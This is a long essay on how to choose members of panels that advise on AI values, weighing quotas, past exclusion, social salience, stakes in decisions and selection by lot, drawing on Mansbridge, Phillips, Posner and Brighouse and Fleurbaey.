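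In her reply, Mansbridge accepts the distinction and agrees that she had not sufficiently stressed situations where "only power can counteract power". She denies having expected dominant groups to act well without outside pressure. She is now much more favourable to some quotas outside the United States, partly because of Ana Catalano Weeks's research on wealthy democracies. Weeks found that legal quotas on parties can come to seem natural, and that they affect policy most on the political right and on uncrystallized issues such as parental leave. Mansbridge thinks it would be politically very hard to extend legal quotas beyond gender. She says her four contexts still seem relevant in most cases.

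Quotas solve only part of the problem, because somebody has to impose them. A legislature can impose a quota on an unwilling party, but on a global AI panel, the company or governments choosing the members are usually the ones who would have to adopt it.

### When a claim expires

Mansbridge holds that special measures will no longer be needed once reform and social change have removed the barriers, but it is difficult to know when that has happened.

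Counting seats can mislead about whether a group still has a claim to be present. Mansbridge notes that 57 percent of Democratic members of the House in 2020 were white, while 64 percent of the population identified as white in that year's census. By that comparison, people of colour taken together no longer had a claim within that party, though they did among Republicans. But she attributes the Democratic figure to strong expectations within the party, and warns that such norms tend to work only when they also help to win elections. If the expectations disappear, the numbers may fall, as they did for Danish Social Democratic women after their party dropped its quota. A fairer test would be to relax the quota or norm for a time, and end the claim only if members of the group are still chosen in similar numbers.

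Williams's two conditions make it clearer when a claim ends. A group's claim lapses when the present inequality ends, even if the group still remembers the injustice. Members lose only their special claim to seats and can still ask for apologies or compensation, though they may feel they are being asked to forget.

Some claims to representation are permanent. In the same set of essays, Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin describe Indigenous representation in New Zealand, which Dovi and Wolbrecht present as a limit to arguments from changing circumstances. Mansbridge agrees that where a treaty gives a people a specific right to be represented and does not violate human rights, its members should always represent it, and she calls her four contexts "close to irrelevant" in such cases. She would worry if a dominant group claimed the same right because of its own unique culture. The treaty matters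 partly because of the long history of injustice surrounding it.

For every other group, the form of the seat matters as much as how long it lasts. Mansbridge ranks the options by how easily people can change them, from constitutional quotas, the hardest to change, to scholarships, childcare and help with campaign costs, the easiest. Bodies that appoint members for short terms have an advantage because they can reconsider each claim when the terms end.

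### What counts as exclusion from AI

The bodies that advise on AI values are only a few years old. An organiser can count who sits on them, but will seldom find proof that anyone deliberately kept a group off. A criterion based on past exclusion therefore has to draw on the history of computing, of the text used to train models, or of politics at large.

Some exclusion from computing is deliberate and well documented, such as the United States' restrictions on selling its most advanced chips to China. But Mansbridge asks about people's chance to represent themselves, and the Chinese government has a considerable voice in international talks on AI. Exclusion from computing as a profession matters more, because expert panels recruit from it. Mansbridge cites a similar pattern in politics, where women's share of American state legislators rose between 1970 and 1984 in step with their share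 of lawyers. Both trends may have had a common cause. But if panels pick from a narrow profession, organisers who look only at the final choice will find nothing wrong.

Groups are usually missing from training data because of neglect, since developers collect the text that is easiest to get, but in some cases past mistreatment contributed. Governments in several countries punished schoolchildren for speaking minority languages, and those languages have little written material today partly because fewer people learned to use them. This is the kind of lasting effect Mansbridge has in mind. Even so, collecting more text might repair the gap better than a seat would. A seat is more useful for questions that can't be answered by collecting more text, such as whether the speakers want a company to train on their sacred stories.

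Exclusion from politics in general fits her reasoning best, because the mistrust it creates spreads beyond the institution that caused it. In *Recognition, Repair & the Reconstruction of "Square One"*, which is about racial injustice in the United States, Ward (2022) argues that a fresh start is always built on what came before, and that traces of the past remain visible. By analogy, people whose own officials have long ignored them have little reason to expect better from a new panel.

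A history of exclusion is far too broad a criterion for a global body. Almost every country once denied women the vote, and colonial governments denied self-rule to most of Africa and much of Asia. Together, those two histories cover most of humanity. The criterion also gives little guidance on who should take the seat. The philosopher Taiwo complains that when people are called on to listen to the most affected, they usually give authority to whoever best fits a social category, whatever that person has lived through. For example, a minister's son from a former colony would count as colonised even if he was educated abroad and his family had governed the country since independence. Organisers would need to ask who is shut out now within each country, as well as which countries were shut out before.

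The answer will sometimes embarrass a government that nominates members. A state that keeps women or a religious minority out of public life can nominate only men from the majority, or a woman it trusts to repeat the official view. Clayton and colleagues' argument applies directly to such nominations, and the organisers cannot assume that these nominations will improve over time. Organisers can refuse to let governments fill the seats alone, and take open applications from people no ministry has approved, including those who have had to leave the country.

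## Social salience as the criterion

The criteria of structural disadvantage and past exclusion both require an organiser to judge whether a group is oppressed now or was wrongly excluded in the past. Social salience requires less, because the organiser only has to find out which categories people already use when they deal with one another.

### What makes a group salient

The idea of social salience comes from the philosophy of discrimination. An employer who turns down an applicant for being a woman discriminates against her. Few people would say the same of an employer who turns someone down for a dull cover letter, so philosophers need a criterion for which traits count. According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, the trait must mark membership of a socially salient group. A group is socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it shapes how they treat one another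 across many settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a condition of this kind in the standard account of discrimination, and says that groups based on race, religion and gender meet it. Because the definition depends on perception, a landlord who refuses an applicant a flat because he wrongly takes him for a Muslim still discriminates against him.

Handedness fails the criterion of social salience. People may notice that someone is left-handed, but employers, landlords and future in-laws don't ask about it. It did matter at school when teachers made left-handed children switch hands, but one setting is not enough. Eye colour fails more clearly, since people admire it but hardly ever act on it. Sex meets the criterion nearly everywhere, because it affects people's names, clothes, jobs and pay, and how strangers speak to them. Caste meets it in much of India, where a surname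 can reveal it and where it still influences whom people marry, but not in Peru, where a shopkeeper would learn nothing from the same surname.

### The case for it

Social salience is an attractive criterion because it keeps the list of groups short. It excludes redheads, left-handers and nearly all of the "combinations of people" that Sher thought would have an equal claim, because nobody treats them as groups.

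Social salience also lets people agree on a list of groups without first agreeing on a theory of justice. American fundamentalists were a hard case for Young because whether they qualified depended on which culture one took to be dominant. Two organisers who disagree about that could still find out how differently neighbours, employers and in-laws treat fundamentalists. For ethnic groups, there is some evidence that observers agree. In *Regional and Ethnic Minorities* (2020), the political scientist Didier Ruedin reports from his earlier research that different sources tend to identify the same salient divisions within a country and give similar counts of the legislators in each group.

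Salience can supply a reason for presence as well as a way to sort people into groups. If other people treat someone as a member of a group in many parts of life, that person learns things that others don't. Phillips's argument for presence relies on this kind of knowledge, which people don't gain from having green eyes.

But the criterion covers privileged groups as readily as disadvantaged ones. Men are as salient as women, and the highest castes as salient as the lowest. This suits a theory of discrimination, since an employer can discriminate against a man, but not a theory of who should get extra seats. Ruedin notes that two salient groups, white South Africans and Chinese Trinidadians, hold more than their share of seats in the legislature. Salience therefore has to be combined with a question like Mansbridge's first one, whether the group has fewer members on the body than chance would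 give it. Low numbers can also be evidence of salience. Ruedin points out that where an ethnic boundary is irrelevant to politics, chance alone should give the group's members a fair number of seats, so if they are still missing, the boundary probably matters more than it seems to.

### Groups that cut across parties

Salience also bears on how to include a group once it qualifies. Mala Htun reported in *Is Gender like Ethnicity?* (2004) that some fifty countries officially allocate political power by gender, ethnicity or both. Electoral democracies tend to reserve legislative seats for ethnic groups, but for women they tend to use candidate quotas, which require each party to nominate a certain share of women.

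Htun explains this by how each group relates to the parties. Women belong to and vote for every party, so a quota can make room for them inside existing parties. Ethnic groups often support particular parties. A quota inside the majority's party would then bring in minority members who answer to a rival party's leaders, whereas reserved seats let the minority in without depending on those leaders. Northern Ireland, which Phillips uses as an example, has this second kind of division. Catholics and Protestants there largely coincide with nationalists and unionists, so nobody would think a settlement fair if it gave either side majority power.

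The pattern has held up reasonably well for minorities. *Electoral quotas and group representation* (2020) finds that, with a few exceptions, quotas for racial and ethnic minorities are still reserved seats. The groups range from indigenous peoples in Colombia and New Zealand to small national communities in Eastern Europe. Groups and parties seldom match exactly, though. Ruedin warns against treating an ethnic party's seats as the minority's total, because members of the minority may also sit for other parties.

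Htun's distinction also applies to a global AI panel, which has no parties but does have nominators, such as governments, companies and universities. Women live in every country, so organisers can require each nominator to put forward women. But when an ethnic minority lives in several states and governs none of them, each government can plausibly leave it to another to nominate someone from the minority. A rule for nominators will therefore not reach the minority, which needs a seat, or a route to one, that no government controls.

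### The same peoples on two sides of a border

The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi. Daniel Posner used the border as a natural experiment in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), comparing Chewa and Tumbuka villages in each country. The cultural differences between Chewas and Tumbukas were the same in both countries, so culture alone could not explain any difference between the countries in how the two peoples got on.

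Chewas and Tumbukas are political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia. Posner attributes this to the size of each group relative to the country. In Malawi both are large enough for a politician to build a following on, so politicians have reason to appeal to one against the other. In Zambia both are too small to get far in national politics alone.

The study is strong evidence that a cultural difference doesn't become politically important by itself. It is weaker evidence that size is the cause, because two countries differ in many ways. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, promoted the Chewa language and culture for decades, which must have given Tumbukas some cause for resentment. (He may have done it because Chewas were numerous, in which case size still lies behind it.)

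Whoever assembles a panel covering many countries has to establish salience in each country, even for the same ethnic groups. A Chewa member from Zambia might pass as a spokesman for Tumbukas at home, while a Chewa member from Malawi probably would not. The same label can also refer to different groups. Ruedin notes that "Asian" refers to people with origins in countries such as China, Japan or Korea in the United States, and in India and Pakistan in the United Kingdom. A company that told its American and British offices to recruit an Asian member could end up with two people who have little in common, without learning which divisions matter within Asia.

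An organiser could keep a short worldwide list of categories that are salient almost everywhere, such as sex, and ask people in each country which others matter there. But if each of the United Nations' 193 member states named just two groups, a panel with one seat for each would need 386 seats. Local answers are therefore more useful for designing a large survey than for filling a small panel.

If Posner's explanation is right, a worldwide panel may also divide along lines that hardly matter in the members' home towns. Chewas and Tumbukas, like most ethnic groups, would be tiny on such a panel, so members looking for allies would do better to combine by region, religion or language. Organisers who allocate seats by region give them another reason to combine that way.

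### Groups that salience misses

Posner's findings also point to a weakness in the criterion. If politicians help to make a group salient, a rule that gives seats to salient groups rewards those whose leaders have already made them so. In Malawi, an association for another people, the Lhomwe, has led a cultural revival since 2008. The association had close ties to a governing party of the time, and many Malawians see the revival as a way of winning votes. A rule based on salience would count the revival in the Lhomwe's favour whatever its motive, and would give leaders of other groups a reason to start one.

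Ruedin says it can be useful for researchers to study only politically relevant groups, but that ethnic identity may matter most to people whom formal politics largely leaves out. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition avoids part of this problem because it concerns how people treat one another in daily life, and a group with no party or association can still face insults at work. But an organiser will find election results and lists of associations much more easily than evidence about daily life, and is likely to start using political salience instead of social salience without noticing.

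Even the daily-life version misses people whose disadvantage nobody perceives. Adults without identity papers may be unable to open a bank account, rent a flat legally or register a phone. Rules place them in the same position, so they form a series in Young's later sense and could qualify as structurally disadvantaged. But they aren't socially salient. Strangers can't tell that they lack papers, they have good reason not to say so, and hardly anyone treats them differently until a clerk asks for a document. Ruedin notes that researchers on representation have seldom studied sexuality along with ethnicity, partly because sexuality is not readily visible. People who hide a trait to avoid mistreatment make their group less salient.

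### The essentialism objection

Giving seats to a category may also harden it. Reserved seats can encourage people to found parties for a single group. Ruedin cites evidence that many minority legislators are reluctant to act for their own group but feel pressed to. Ruedin also cites American studies in which legislators from the majority became less responsive to black constituents because they assumed black colleagues would look after them. Mansbridge accepts that separate institutions for subgroups can weaken ties within the larger group, but thinks the effect depends on the arrangements. The American Psychological Association seemed to break up into separate subassociations after its sections gained power, while the American Political Science Association seemed to become livelier. She knew of no comparative studies that explained such differences.

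This worry rests on the charge of essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a common nature. Phillips divides the objection into two questions, whether it is possible to sort citizens by gender, ethnicity or race for political purposes, and whether it is desirable.

The doubt about whether group representation is possible starts from how much a group's members differ. Women disagree on many political issues, as do black people and Muslims. Many reject the label others give them, and Phillips says one can't just dismiss this as false consciousness. Children of mixed marriages and migrants often have identities that don't fit a single category. No one can separate the part of a person that is purely "woman" from her race, class and age.

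Mansbridge adds that people who assume a group has a common nature tend to model it on the group's most powerful members. Feminist organisations that appealed to sisterhood mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women. Black feminists who challenged them then wrote of a single "Afrocentric standpoint", as if all black women shared it. The assumption also counts against women as representatives, because if "it is impossible for men to represent women", as one writer she quotes put it, then it is impossible for women to represent men.

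The objection on desirability is that official categories may trap people in identities they are trying to leave. Phillips cites Nancy Fraser's point that much of the politics of women and racial minorities has aimed to put gender and race "out of business", so that people no longer suffer for either. A demand for seats as women or as black people seems to work against that aim.

In theory, social salience is the least essentialist of the criteria, because it requires only that other people treat someone as a member of a group, whatever the members are like. But it favours traits that strangers can see, and Mansbridge thinks that biological markers such as skin colour make essentialism worse, by encouraging people to see what the members have in common as biological when it is historical.

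### Replies from Phillips and Mansbridge

Phillips's basic reply, which she also gives to people who would see only individuals, is that exclusion already works through these categories. Her preference for including a group's members over seating its delegates answers more of the objection. She says that choosing delegates mostly engages a group's core members, whereas organisers who only spread seats more evenly assume that experience affects judgement, without assuming that the members agree. She thinks this looser version is open to criticism only from people who think difference should not matter at all.

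Dahlerup doubts that the distinction solves the problem. If women should have seats just because they are half the population, she says, it doesn't matter what they do with them, and nobody has to claim that women share anything. But Phillips also hopes that women will bring experiences and interests that men would miss, which raises the question of what women have in common again. Dahlerup is right about this. Phillips has a partial answer, because she needs to claim only that women on the whole are likely to notice some things that men on the whole will not. That is a much weaker claim than a shared nature, and evidence can count against it. But the organiser still has to assign each member to a category, and Phillips's reply gives no help when someone objects to the category.

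Mansbridge doesn't think anyone can get rid of essentialism entirely. Most people who think of a table picture a brown one with four legs, she says, and they simplify groups in the same way. But organisers can make their reasons contingent, as her screen does, so that a claim ends when the barriers that justified it do. This reply works better for past exclusion than for salience, because a category can stay salient after the barriers are gone, as sex probably would in a fully equal society. An organiser who justified seats by salience alone would have no reason to end them, even after the barriers were gone.

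Her other remedy is to choose representatives from the same group who differ from one another. She thinks that African Americans were better represented by a Congress that included both William Gray, who as chairman of the House Budget Committee did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa, than by a Congress with only one of them. Seeing both men in office made it harder to believe in a single black point of view. The remedy needs at least two seats per group, which a worldwide panel of forty can seldom provide. Its organisers could get some of the same effect over time by choosing successors who are likely to disagree with the members they replace, and by letting people describe themselves in their own words or decline to be counted under any label.

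## Stakes in the decision as the criterion

Organisers who use stakes as the criterion start from the decision and look for the people whose interests it could help or harm most. Under the first three criteria, the list of groups is the same whatever a panel is about to decide, so women have as strong a claim to seats on a panel about how a chatbot should format dates as on one about pregnancy advice.

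### The all-affected principle

The simplest version is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code and say that many people credit its modern form to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1970 Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a claim to vote in another country's elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

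Fung and Gray give the example of a billionaire in a Neal Stephenson novel who cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. Some places get a milder climate and others worse storms, but people abroad have no democratic way to stop him. A company that sets the rules for a model with users all over the world is in a similar position.

It is hard to say whom a decision affects. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin rejected the view that it affects only the people whose situation it actually changes. Lagerspetz (2015), a critic of the all-affected principle, sets out Goodin's reasons in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Suppose an AI company has money for one project, either a signing avatar for deaf users or better recognition of a regional accent. If it chooses the accent, nothing changes for deaf signers, so on the view Goodin rejected they had no claim to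 be consulted, even though they missed out on the avatar. That view would also require an organiser to know the result before choosing the people who were to help reach it.

Goodin concluded that everyone who could be affected by any of the possible decisions has a claim. Since a company could always have spent the same money or time on something else, this includes nearly everyone. Goodin accepted that, ideally, people everywhere should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", but admitted that nobody could run such a system.

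Other theorists have tried to narrow the principle. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends counting only actual effects. Mark Warren, in *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, counts effects on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Either reading would shorten the list of people with a claim to take part in a decision about a village school, but neither shortens it much for a general-purpose AI system, which can change how most people learn, work and get advice.

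Goodin thought it didn't matter if too many people took part, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote on old prejudices or on their opinions about how others should live. He imagines a million unaffected people voting on a decision that affects only a thousand. Goodin's argument fails here even if the million toss coins. Among the million, one side would lead by more than a thousand votes about a third of the time, so the affected thousand would lose about one decision in six even if they all agreed. The harm is clearer on a panel, where a person with no stake takes a seat that someone with a stake could have had.

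### Left-handers and surgical instruments

Mansbridge answers the question about left-handers by separating two jobs of a representative body. When members deliberate, they are trying to understand a problem, so each group that might add relevant information or perspectives should ideally have someone to speak for it. When they vote to settle a conflict of interests, each side should have votes in proportion to its numbers. Left-handers therefore need a voice when a body discusses the design of surgical instruments, and votes when their interests conflict with other people's. On most subjects they have no claim as left-handers.

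She says the same of redheads, Lithuanians and the uneducated. Redheads have a higher risk of melanoma than most people, so a panel on how a chatbot should answer questions about moles and sunburn would have a reason to hear from one of them. That reason would not apply to a panel on election news.

Which groups have a stake depends on the agenda, so whoever writes the agenda has a good deal of power over who is included. If a company asks a panel to discuss accuracy in medical answers, almost every user has a stake, but if it asks about advice on ending a pregnancy, women of childbearing age have a much larger stake than anyone else. The company may have the same chatbot answers in mind in both cases.

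A standing panel is also difficult to fill this way. Members may serve for a year or more, and Mansbridge herself says that the content of a deliberation is often unpredictable. Organisers could keep a small permanent core and bring in extra members for each subject, with full rights to speak and vote on it. The core members would still have an advantage, since they would know how the panel works and probably help to choose the subjects.

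Mansbridge doesn't insist that left-handers cast legislative votes themselves, since a right-handed politician who would lose the next election by ignoring them has enough reason to vote their way. Members of an AI panel don't face an election, so a group whose interests conflict with others' needs its own members on the panel more than it would in a parliament.

### Power in proportion to stakes

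When a group's interests conflict with others', Mansbridge goes by the number of people in it, however much each stands to lose. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) think the size of the loss should count too, on the principle that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes."

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define a person's stake as how much the choice between the options could affect that person's interests, including their money and how well their life goes. Strong feelings alone don't create a stake, so a man who merely hates the idea of strangers asking a chatbot about contraception has no stake in the answers they get. Equal votes suit the special case in which everyone has about the same at stake, as citizens arguably do in a national election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the principle that someone with no stake should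 have no formal power to explain why towns should settle local matters and why individuals should decide for themselves what to believe.

Suppose a hundred people in three groups, A, B and C, share a panel of forty seats. The numbers are invented, and each person can stand for thousands of people, since otherwise group C would have to send all its members.

| Group | People | Stake per person | Seats by headcount | People × stake | Seats by stakes |
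|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 24 | 60 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 12 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 40 | 160 | 40 |

The stakes add up to 160 units, so each seat represents four. Suppose A wants a rule that would give each of its members one unit, but take two units from each member of B and four from each member of C. If seats are allocated by headcount, the rule passes by 24 votes to 16, although A gains only 60 units and the others lose 100. If seats are allocated by stakes, it fails by 15 to 25.

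Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. If each person's voting weight equals the difference the choice between two options would make to them, and everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total well-being always wins. The total can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, as long as the voting weights do the same. The method also avoids cycles, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X, because each option has a single total and the totals put the options in order.

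People sometimes object that anyone who knew the stakes this precisely would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that a stake shows how much a choice matters to someone, but not which option is better for them. An organiser may be confident that deaf people have a lot at stake in a signing avatar without knowing whether they want one.

The proof is hard to apply to panels because it needs separate weights for each pair of options. Someone may have a lot at stake between X and Y and almost nothing between Y and Z. Five draft rules make ten pairs, and a chair could change the voting weights for each pair but not who was in the room. The drafts also usually come out of the discussion itself, after the organisers have filled the seats. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, reject Brighouse and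 Fleurbaey's version but also tie the weight of a vote to how much the particular decision affects the voter.

A group's share of seats can also differ from its share of power. If each group in the example votes as a bloc, any two groups can outvote the third, so C has as much power with ten seats as A has with fifteen. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept such gaps. They would allocate voting weights instead of trying to equalise some index of real influence, partly because weights are easier to adjust than such an index is in a small body.

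A more basic objection is that unequal votes create a hierarchy. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny as saying that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say," but defends weighted votes where people's stakes differ. In favour of this view, the weights would change from decision to decision, so somebody with four votes today might have one tomorrow. The objection is much stronger if the same people always have more votes, as has happened. Lagerspetz notes that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid. Part of the justification for such systems was that public decisions affected large taxpayers more.

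Most AI panels only advise, so the dispute over votes matters less for them than it would for a parliament. Brighouse and Fleurbaey apply their principle to formal power, such as votes and vetoes, and to illegitimate influence, such as bribes, but not to the influence people gain by giving others good reasons, which is most of the influence an adviser has. Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for equal votes, but still thinks that people normally have a right to be heard on decisions that significantly affect their lives. That weaker right suits an advisory panel well. It would give C at least a voice, even if people couldn't agree that C should have ten seats.

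### Measuring stakes before the panel sits

Any allocation by stakes depends on someone's estimate of the stakes. If group A persuaded the organiser that its members had a stake of 2 each instead of 1, it would get 22 of the 40 seats and regain its majority. Averages can also mislead. If 54 of A's 60 members had nothing at stake and the other six had a stake of 10 each, the average would still be 1, and all 15 of A's seats could go to people the decision doesn't affect. To avoid this, the organiser would have to define the groups by their members' stakes.

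The problem is acute with general-purpose AI because nearly everyone has some stake, and groups differ only in how much. Goodin's more recent chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) offers one way to compare stakes. He argues that people who live near one another have had reason to decide things together because their dealings tend to be frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain to occur. He thinks the vote should also extend to distant people where dealings with them are like that. He says that how far any given law affects people abroad is an empirical question.

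An organiser could apply the same four features to people's dealings with an AI system, but the features may conflict. An office worker who polishes emails with a chatbot all day uses it far more often than a villager who asks it twice a year about a sick child because the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, yet the villager probably has more at stake. Companies have the usage records, which could also mislead them about languages. If a model handles a language badly, speakers of that language will use the model less, and so will appear to have little at stake.

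Many affected people don't use the system. A recruiter may ask a chatbot to summarise job applications, and the applicants will never see what it wrote. A husband may ask how to read his wife's messages without her knowing. She has more at stake in the answer than he does, but she can't say so because she doesn't know he asked. An organiser also can't easily measure uncrystallized interests, which nobody has yet put into words.

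Even with perfect records, somebody would have to decide what counts as a harm and how to compare harms. Mansbridge says in a note that people will often dispute which perspectives are useful and which interests conflict. Lagerspetz thinks that weighted schemes assume agreement about the issues, the interests affected, the size of the effects and the fair way to balance them, and that most political disputes are about those things. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not claim otherwise, since they say that stakes have to come from a theory of justice and that defining them without one will sometimes work against justice.

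Organisers who disagree about justice can still use social salience, but they will disagree about how to measure stakes. If an AI company's shareholders could lose billions because of a new rule, an organiser who measured stakes in money would give them most of the seats. An organiser who already accepted Brighouse and Fleurbaey's measure, which concerns how well people's lives go, would give them far fewer.

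Some people with a stake may need protection that doesn't depend on having a seat on a panel. *Defining the demos* argues that a democracy should enfranchise people who can act as its members, not everyone with an interest in its decisions, and should be forbidden to impose harmful side effects on outsiders. A company could similarly rule out some harms before any panel met, such as helping one person spy on another. This would protect a wife who doesn't know her husband has asked for such help, and whom no method of recruitment could reach. Someone still has to decide which harms to rule out, and the people these rules would protect may know about harms nobody else has thought of.

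### An open invitation

One way to avoid measuring stakes is to let people report their own. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a procedure for governments considering how to respond to an AI system. Policymakers, independent experts and the developers would discuss the system's effects on society with the affected parties, who would identify themselves by answering an open invitation. Interpreters would also take part, explaining the technical points and helping to convey what affected people say.

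When people can say for themselves whether they have a stake in a decision, some will describe effects that no official had considered, because they know things about their own lives that an organiser doesn't. Groups also don't need anyone's permission to be on the list, which partly answers the complaint that an organiser's list always leaves somebody out.

Fourie doesn't say who would answer the invitation, but it isn't hard to guess. To answer, people must hear about it, understand its language, know that the system affects them and think a reply is worth the time. Companies that build products on the system would meet all four conditions, as would publishers, professional associations and campaign groups with staff. Most individuals who answered would be people who had already suffered a harm they could trace to the system, such as illustrators who had lost clients to it. The rejected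 job applicants would be missing, as would most people who don't read the invitation's language. The American health planning boards attracted doctors more readily than patients for much the same reason. The people who come forward are therefore likely to have large, visible stakes. Hardly anyone would come forward about a harm that is small for each person but spread over millions.

Fourie's procedure also has a gap at the start. Before the main discussion, a smaller group that is supposed to include representatives of the affected parties settles the discussion's scope and the criteria for choosing participants. So somebody has to identify some affected people before the procedure for finding them is complete. At the end, interpreters check whether the discussions fairly represented what the participants contributed, but Fourie doesn't assign anyone to look for people who never took part.

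An organiser could use the open invitation to discover groups instead of to fill seats. The replies would show which stakes people already recognise. The organiser could then look for unrecognised stakes directly, for example by asking a random sample of job applicants, or health workers in places where few people replied. The organiser would still do most of the work of judging stakes, but with better information and a public record of who had come forward.

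### Sign languages and honesty

Stakes work best as a criterion when a decision matters a great deal to a few identifiable people and very little to everyone else. Suppose a company wants a rule on how its models answer questions about sign languages, such as whether they are full languages (they are) or whether a parent's deaf child should learn to sign. The rule would matter a great deal to deaf signers, deaf children and their families, interpreters and teachers of the deaf, while most other people could accept almost any rule.

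A list based on stakes would be better here than one based on disability alone. Most deaf children have hearing parents, so a disability quota would miss most of the parents who will act on a model's advice. The quota might also be filled by a blind member who knows no more about signing than anyone else. A stakes-based list would include people who disagree, since some parents want their child to concentrate on speech and many deaf adults regret not having learned to sign early. By Mansbridge's test, both sides should have a voice in the discussion, and a vote if the company holds one on the rule. Sign languages differ from country to country, so a signer from one country could not speak for all signers, but an organiser would at least know where to look for the others.

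Stakes give an organiser little help in choosing groups when the decision is a general rule on honesty. One such rule is whether a model may ever tell a user a comforting falsehood, such as that a dull novel is brilliant. Everyone who asks a model anything has an interest in a true answer, and many also have some interest in kindness. Someone who relies on a model for medical advice has more to lose from a lie than someone who uses it to write limericks, but those two people could belong to any nation, religion or age group, and either could be in the other's position next year.

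People's stakes differ again if the panel turns to particular cases. Whether a model should keep reminding a woman with dementia that her husband is dead matters most to people with dementia and those who care for them. An organiser could therefore choose people from many walks of life to set the general rule and people with high stakes to consider its exceptions. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, people with roughly equal stakes should have roughly equal power, so everyone should have a roughly equal share in setting the general rule. The panel has far too few seats for everyone, but an organiser can give each person the same chance of being chosen.

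## Choosing members by lot without a list of groups

An equal lottery, the pure form of microcosmic representation, is the simplest way to give everyone the same chance of a seat. If organisers draw forty people at random from the world's eight billion people, nobody has to decide whether disability or red hair gives a group a claim to be present.

### The case for naming no groups

An equal lottery gives every trait its share of the seats on average, even traits the organisers never thought about, just as it would give left-handers their share of a random thousand people. The criteria of structural disadvantage, past exclusion, social salience and stakes each miss some people, often people nobody has noticed, such as adults without identity papers or job applicants whose letters a chatbot has summarised. A lottery is as likely to pick them as anyone else, provided their names are in the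 draw. It also covers combinations of traits, so if young disabled women are 2 percent of the population, they will on average be 2 percent of the panel, even if no list mentions them.

Under a lottery, group leaders also can't win seats by reviving their group's identity or by showing that it is worse off than its rivals, and a government can't fill the seats with people it trusts. Members chosen by lot have less reason to speak as "the woman" or "the Muslim" on the panel, which weakens the essentialism objection.

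Many theorists also value an equal chance of being chosen for its own sake. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) cites Engelstad, who called it the "strongest normative argument in favour of sortition" (choosing decision-makers by lot).

### How often chance leaves a group out

The average hides how much one panel can differ from the next. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population. The chance that the first person drawn is not a member is 1 − p. In a very large population, taking one person out barely changes the shares, so the chance is the same at every draw. The chance that all n draws miss the group is therefore 1 − p multiplied by itself n times:

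(1 − p)^n

If a panel of 100 is chosen by lot, the chance that a group with 1 percent of the population has no members on it is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent. The same reasoning gives the chance that a group gets two or more members.

| Group's share | Seats | Members on average | Chance of none | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 67% | 6% |
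| 5% | 40 | 2 | 13% | 60% |
| 16% | 40 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 99% |

One percent of the world's population is about eighty million people, more than live in France. A worldwide panel of forty chosen by lot would have no member from a given group of that size about two times in three. If humanity were divided into a hundred such groups, a panel of a hundred would on average miss thirty-seven of them. A panel needs about 300 seats to bring the chance of missing a particular group below 5 percent. For a group with 16 percent of the population, the usual estimate for disabled people worldwide, the risk is close to zero even with forty seats.

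An equal lottery protects large groups well but small ones badly. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, distinguish a lottery's guarantees before the draw from its result. Before the draw, each group can expect seats in proportion to its size. But the draw produces only one panel, and a group left off it gains nothing from having had a fair chance of selection.

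### Who answers the invitation

These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to serve, and most people don't. In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia began recruiting a citizens' assembly to review its voting system. The province's elections agency drew names at random from the voters' list, balanced by district, sex and age. According to the technical report of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, the 23,034 letters sent drew 1,715 replies, or about 7 percent. Only 964 people, about 4 percent, came to a selection meeting.

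The people who replied were not a random sample of those who got a letter. About 10 percent of people aged 56 to 70 replied, against 4 percent of those over 70. The younger of these groups made up 17 percent of the province's adults and held 28 percent of the seats, while the over-70s made up 14 percent of adults and held 6 percent. In *Designing Deliberative Democracy*, a review of the main academic book on the assembly, Snider (2008) complains that nobody collected data on why the others declined.

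Flanigan and colleagues say that response rates are typically between 2 and 5 percent and that volunteers tend to include too many college graduates. A lottery that gives every volunteer an equal chance would pass that bias on to the panel. Adding seats would reduce the effect of chance but not the bias, because the extra members would come from the same volunteers.

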